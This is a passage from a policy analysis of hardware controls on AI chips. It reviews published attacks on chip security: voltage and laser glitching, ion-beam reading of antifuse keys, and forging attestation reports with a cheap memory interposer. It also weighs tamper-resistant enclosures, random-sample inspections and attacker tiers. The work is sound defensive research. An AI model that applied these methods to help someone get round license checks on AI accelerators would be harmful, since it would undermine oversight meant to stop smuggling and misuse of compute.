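The equipment is cheap, but an attacker has to fit it to every machine and leave it there, because the chip checks the key again at each restart. At an hour of labor per chip, 10,000 chips would take about five person-years, which the $1 billion project that the off-switch design is meant to stop could afford. This estimate assumes that an AI chip is as easy to disturb as AMD's processor, and nobody has shown that publicly.

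The same attack can extract the secret keys a processor uses to sign reports about itself. This scales better, because the thief can then use the keys against other machines. According to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*, AMD replied that this was not a remote attack. Buhren answered that it required no physical tampering in the data center and that firmware updates could not stop it. Both were right, because the attacker needs physical access to one processor but not to the victim's. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, researchers later attacked the same component in two of those generations with parts costing about $200, and defeated disk encryption that relied on that component alone.

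### A public test of a protected microcontroller

Unlike AMD's Secure Processor, the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that sells for about a dollar, was designed to withstand owners who disturb its voltage. It has circuits that detect glitches and halt the chip, a coprocessor that repeats important checks, and random delays that make an attack harder to time. When Raspberry Pi launched the chip in August 2024, it offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret stored inside.

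When nobody claimed the prize in the first month, Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries succeeded, and the company paid each winner the full amount. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, found another way to break its security. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that broke secure boot despite the countermeasures, along with a method of reading the secret directly.

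| Who | Method | What went wrong | Fix in the revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting power to the settings memory | The chip loaded the wrong security settings and reopened its debugging port | New circuitry around the memory |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | One function trusted a value that it should have checked | New startup code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The chip checked the signature on genuine firmware but ran other code | New startup code |
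| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Two faults left the secret memory unlocked | New startup code |
| IOActive | Ion beam | The secret was readable from the memory itself | None |

Cullen's attack exploited one of the chip's own defenses. The designers had the chip read a known value next to each important setting to detect power faults. During a fault, the memory could return this known value in place of the real settings, and the value happened to switch protections off.

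Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* acknowledges that the company had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults reliably, and the cost of laser attacks. At the highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough for attacks to remain practical. They didn't detect electromagnetic pulses or laser light because these affected such small areas.

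Raspberry Pi released a revised RP2350 chip about a year after launch, stopped making the old one and withdrew unsold stock. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision fixes the four flaws that involved fault injection. Owners of the old chip can avoid two of these flaws by changing settings, but have no remedy for the other two.

A one-dollar microcontroller is a poor substitute for an H100 in this kind of test, because researchers can cheaply ruin dozens of them and Raspberry Pi publishes far more about its design than Nvidia does. Attackers of AI chips would also have a much larger incentive, since the prizes totaled $80,000 and a working cluster of smuggled AI chips is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The test is better evidence about the defenses than about how hard an H100 is to attack, since designers of license circuits would probably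 use the same defenses.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical way to extract the key from its hardened encryption software by measuring the chip's power use or other physical signals. The software splits sensitive numbers into random parts, a form of secret sharing inside a single chip. Nearly six months later nobody had won, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) made the task easier by removing one of the defenses. But perhaps few specialists had tried, and the protections in the earlier challenge also looked secure until its last months.

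### Reading secrets from fuses

The RP2350 stored its secret in antifuses, tiny connections that a chip makes permanently by applying a high voltage. Manufacturers have long sold antifuses as a particularly safe place for keys. A team from the security firm IOActive rejected that claim in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* after removing the layers above the memory and using an ion beam to see which bits were set.

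The equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university lab rents it out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator, according to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). They estimate one to two weeks of preparation on test chips, then one to two days to extract a key from each target. With eight-hour days, extraction would cost between $1,600 and $9,600 per key.

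For each pair of neighboring bits, the images reveal only whether at least one is set. That is often enough to find a key by trying the remaining possibilities. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each bit as a pair with exactly one of the two set, so that every pair looks the same. A more elaborate attack might still distinguish the two bits in a pair.

Petrie suggested antifuses for two of the alternative off-switch blocks, the one that uses AES and the one that uses no cryptography. IOActive's attack destroys the chip when it reads the memory, so if every chip has different secrets, the extracted secrets can't unlock any working chip. But if many chips share a secret, destroying one could unlock all the others. Attacks like Cullen's and Hextree's are a greater threat to blocks with unique secrets, since they can expose the memory and leave the chip working.

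Antifuses also commonly store the private key with which a chip signs reports. Extracting this key can be useful even if it destroys the chip. If 200 chips in a licensed cluster of 10,000 wore out in a year, the owner could extract their keys and keep signing reports and requesting licenses in their names. In the off-switch design, where nonces don't identify chips, the owner could obtain licenses for 200 smuggled chips this way. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would close this gap if the facility counted them.

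Zonenberg and colleagues tested one antifuse memory design, in a chip with much larger features than an AI accelerator's. They think similar techniques would probably work on other antifuses, but had not tested this.

### Genuine machines and forged reports

Several license schemes depend on attestation reports, such as the proof of use that keyholders could ask for before renewing a license. Confidential computing also relies on these reports. The processor isolates a customer's program from everyone else, including the machine's owner, and signs a report to prove it.

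In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that the owner of a machine could forge attestation reports with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers put a homemade device, built from secondhand parts, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted text. By recording which encrypted texts recurred during a single signing operation, researchers recovered the key that an Intel server uses to sign its reports. The server was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. With that key, the researchers could sign a report with any contents for a machine with no protection running.

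The team's device could observe only one of the 16 memory channels that Intel requires for these features, but this was enough because the owner controls the operating system and can put the important data in that channel.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from AMD's equivalent system, even with its newest protections. Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out weeks earlier but worked only on DDR4, an older kind of memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, the current kind for servers.

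The team ran work with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. The verifier confirmed that a real Nvidia chip had signed the report, but not that this chip was doing the work. Keyholders could make the same mistake if they accepted a report from one registered chip as evidence about a whole rack.

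Tying each license to a chip's identity wouldn't tell keyholders what the cluster was computing, because the attestation report could still describe a harmless program running on another machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its product does not protect against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel had indicated that no update could change how its processors encrypt memory. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, while servers needed up to a terabyte.

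Some services that relied on attestation have since started checking where the machine is. They accept reports only from known cloud facilities or from individual processors on an approved list. This is sensible, but users now have to trust whoever runs the building, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. Keyholders worried about smuggling could accept that for a large, reputable cloud company. But if they worried that a government might misuse its own data center, they would be trusting the party they wanted to check.

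An AI chip's own memory would be harder to intercept this way because it sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an extra device. The weak point is the server around the chip. According to Ansari, a protected environment on the server's main processor verifies the H100's reports, so someone who has broken that environment could misreport what the GPU sent.

### Detectors, repetition and sealed enclosures

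Designers can slow fault injection by repeating a check and halting if the results disagree, a common defense that Petrie and Aarne recommend. Suppose one fault succeeds once in 100 tries and every repetition requires a separate fault. Defeating two checks would then take 10,000 tries on average, and defeating three would take a million. At 1,100 tries an hour, the speed of the AMD attack, two checks would take about nine hours to defeat and three would take about 38 days.

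A slow restart also helps. If a chip took a minute to restart, an attacker could make only 60 attempts an hour and would need almost two years to get past three checks. Operators who rarely restart their chips would hardly notice the delay.

The RP2350 results suggest that the true figures would be lower. Hextree's attack needed two faults, and its pulses caused both fairly reliably, so the chances did not simply multiply. Hextree could also measure the random delays that were meant to disrupt the attack's timing. Repetition works best when the repeated checks use different circuits in different places, which is the argument for thousands of separate security blocks.

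The off-switch blocks might have to be larger than planned. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against power measurement, judging by how much circuitry these features need in smartcards and payment terminals. The main off-switch block stores no secret, so it needs less protection against power measurement than a bank card does, but it would still need glitch detectors.

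The other approach is to keep the attacker's tools away from the chip. A secure enclosure surrounds it with a barrier, such as a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show the damage to an inspector later. A tamper-responsive one has to detect tampering immediately and disable the chip, which requires sensors and a battery that work while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy the chip, including a surge from a capacitor and thousands of antifuses that would permanently damage the circuits.

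Companies already sell tamper-responsive devices for protecting cryptographic keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates such devices at four levels, and the highest level requires a device to detect intrusion from any direction and erase its secrets. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. They could not say how well the four would resist an attack by a government.

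This record is encouraging but thin. The makers publish little about their defenses, so few outsiders can test them, and a certificate shows only that a device passed a laboratory's tests. Keyholders could use level 4 devices for their own keys today. Protecting the AI chip is much harder, because a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through a barrier meant to keep everything out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, or using a sealed loop of liquid that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall.

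A barrier around a whole rack needs less redesign than one around each chip, but one successful break-in exposes every chip in the rack. Technicians also couldn't open the rack to replace a broken part, so it would need built-in spares. False alarms would be expensive too. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly destroyed its chip each year, owners of a million chips would lose 100 of them.

### Finding altered chips by sampling

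Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to discourage large-scale tampering. For newly made devices, Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of about 1 in 1,000. Inspectors would check how each one behaves, try to trigger its self-destruct mechanism, and compare images of its circuits with the approved design. If a fraction p of the devices goes into the sample and n of them are altered, the chance of catching at least one is

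1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of detecting at least one altered device is 63%, assuming inspectors recognize every altered device they examine. Aarne and Petrie work this out in a footnote but mislabel the formula as the chance that no altered device is sampled.

Aarne and Petrie add that detailed imaging is expensive and could be limited to part of the sample. If the alteration were visible only in the circuits and inspectors imaged one sampled device in ten, the effective sampling rate would be 1 in 10,000.

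| Altered devices | Chance of catching one, 1 in 1,000 examined | Chance of catching one, 1 in 10,000 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

Sampling at the higher rate would almost certainly catch an attacker who needs a cluster of 10,000 altered chips, but an attacker who needs only one would almost certainly escape detection. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore suits license enforcement better than protecting secrets, because a few unlicensed chips are not much use.

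Two further measures would make the sampling harder to evade. Each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so nobody could arrange to buy the altered batch. Security researchers could also get randomly chosen devices to attack.

After delivery, inspectors would visit data centers and look for damaged enclosures. Opening 300 chips at random would usually expose an owner who had altered 1% of a cluster. Chips could log when they were off, and the owner would have to explain any shutdown long enough for tampering. Cameras could watch the racks between visits. Petrie and Aarne mention that attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think this would be hard to do undetected on a large fraction of a data center's chips.

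All of this depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are and being allowed in. It does nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved.

### Which attackers could do this

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid fees or reporting and mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license software. Well-resourced non-state groups can also carry out some physical attacks, such as voltage glitches. States have laboratories that can edit circuits, but Ansari thinks editing thousands of chips is implausible even for them. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering the more serious threat from states.

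| Published attack | Equipment | Work to repeat it on the next chip | Lowest tier that could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia mining limit | Ordinary software | One download | Commercial |
| Tegra startup code | USB cable | Minutes | Commercial |
| AMD Secure Processor | Cheap microcontroller | Fit equipment to each machine | Commercial |
| RP2350 faults | Voltage, pulse or laser equipment | Repeat the fault on each chip | Commercial for voltage, non-state for laser |
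| Antifuse reading | Rented ion beam | One to two days, and the chip is destroyed | Non-state |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | None, if a stolen key is reused for forged reports | Commercial |

Going by cost alone, physical attacks are available to weaker attackers than Ansari's tiers suggest. Hobbyists could afford the equipment for TEE.fail, and a company could rent an ion beam for an afternoon. None of the published attacks required a government laboratory.

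Willingness to break the law may separate the tiers of attacker better than money does. A cloud company that fitted glitching equipment to 10,000 accelerators would need dozens of employees to keep quiet about a crime, and it would risk losing its licenses and suppliers. A smuggling network has already accepted such risks. Signed firmware and a real chance of inspection might therefore be enough for large companies, even though the hardware is breakable. The main question for smugglers is whether unlocking a chip costs more than the chip is worth, and an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars can justify a lot of effort.

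A state could do all of this and also order a domestic chipmaker to cooperate. The published record can't show how well state attacks work, because governments don't publish the successful ones.

### Preventing tampering or detecting it

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than complete tamper resistance. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that someone would notice if nuclear material were diverted, but do not make diversion physically impossible. For Ansari's two lower tiers, the hardware should make cheating cost more than complying, and for states it should leave traces that others can find.

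Attackers with modest budgets broke the security of AMD's processors, Intel's servers and the RP2350. In each case the maker had underestimated the attack or had never promised to stop it. Given this record, it would be reckless to promise governments a tamper-proof chip, and governments that believed the promise might see no need for inspections.

Evidence of tampering deters only owners who have something to lose if it is discovered. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, who need to avoid discovery, from overt attackers, who don't. A state that wants to remain in a treaty is a covert attacker, so inspections work well against it. A smuggler with stolen chips doesn't face inspections. Plotters seizing power need their cluster for a few weeks, so a broken seal found the following month comes too late to stop them. Against smugglers or plotters, the chip has to disable itself at the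 moment of tampering. This requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which nobody has yet built for an AI accelerator.

When inspectors find altered chips, the keyholders can penalize the owner. Suppose inspectors find 50 altered chips in a cluster of 10,000. The keyholders can't stop those 50, which no longer check for licenses, but they can refuse to renew the licenses for the other 9,950. This penalty is severe for an owner who altered only a few chips, but it has no effect on one who altered every chip before the inspectors arrived.
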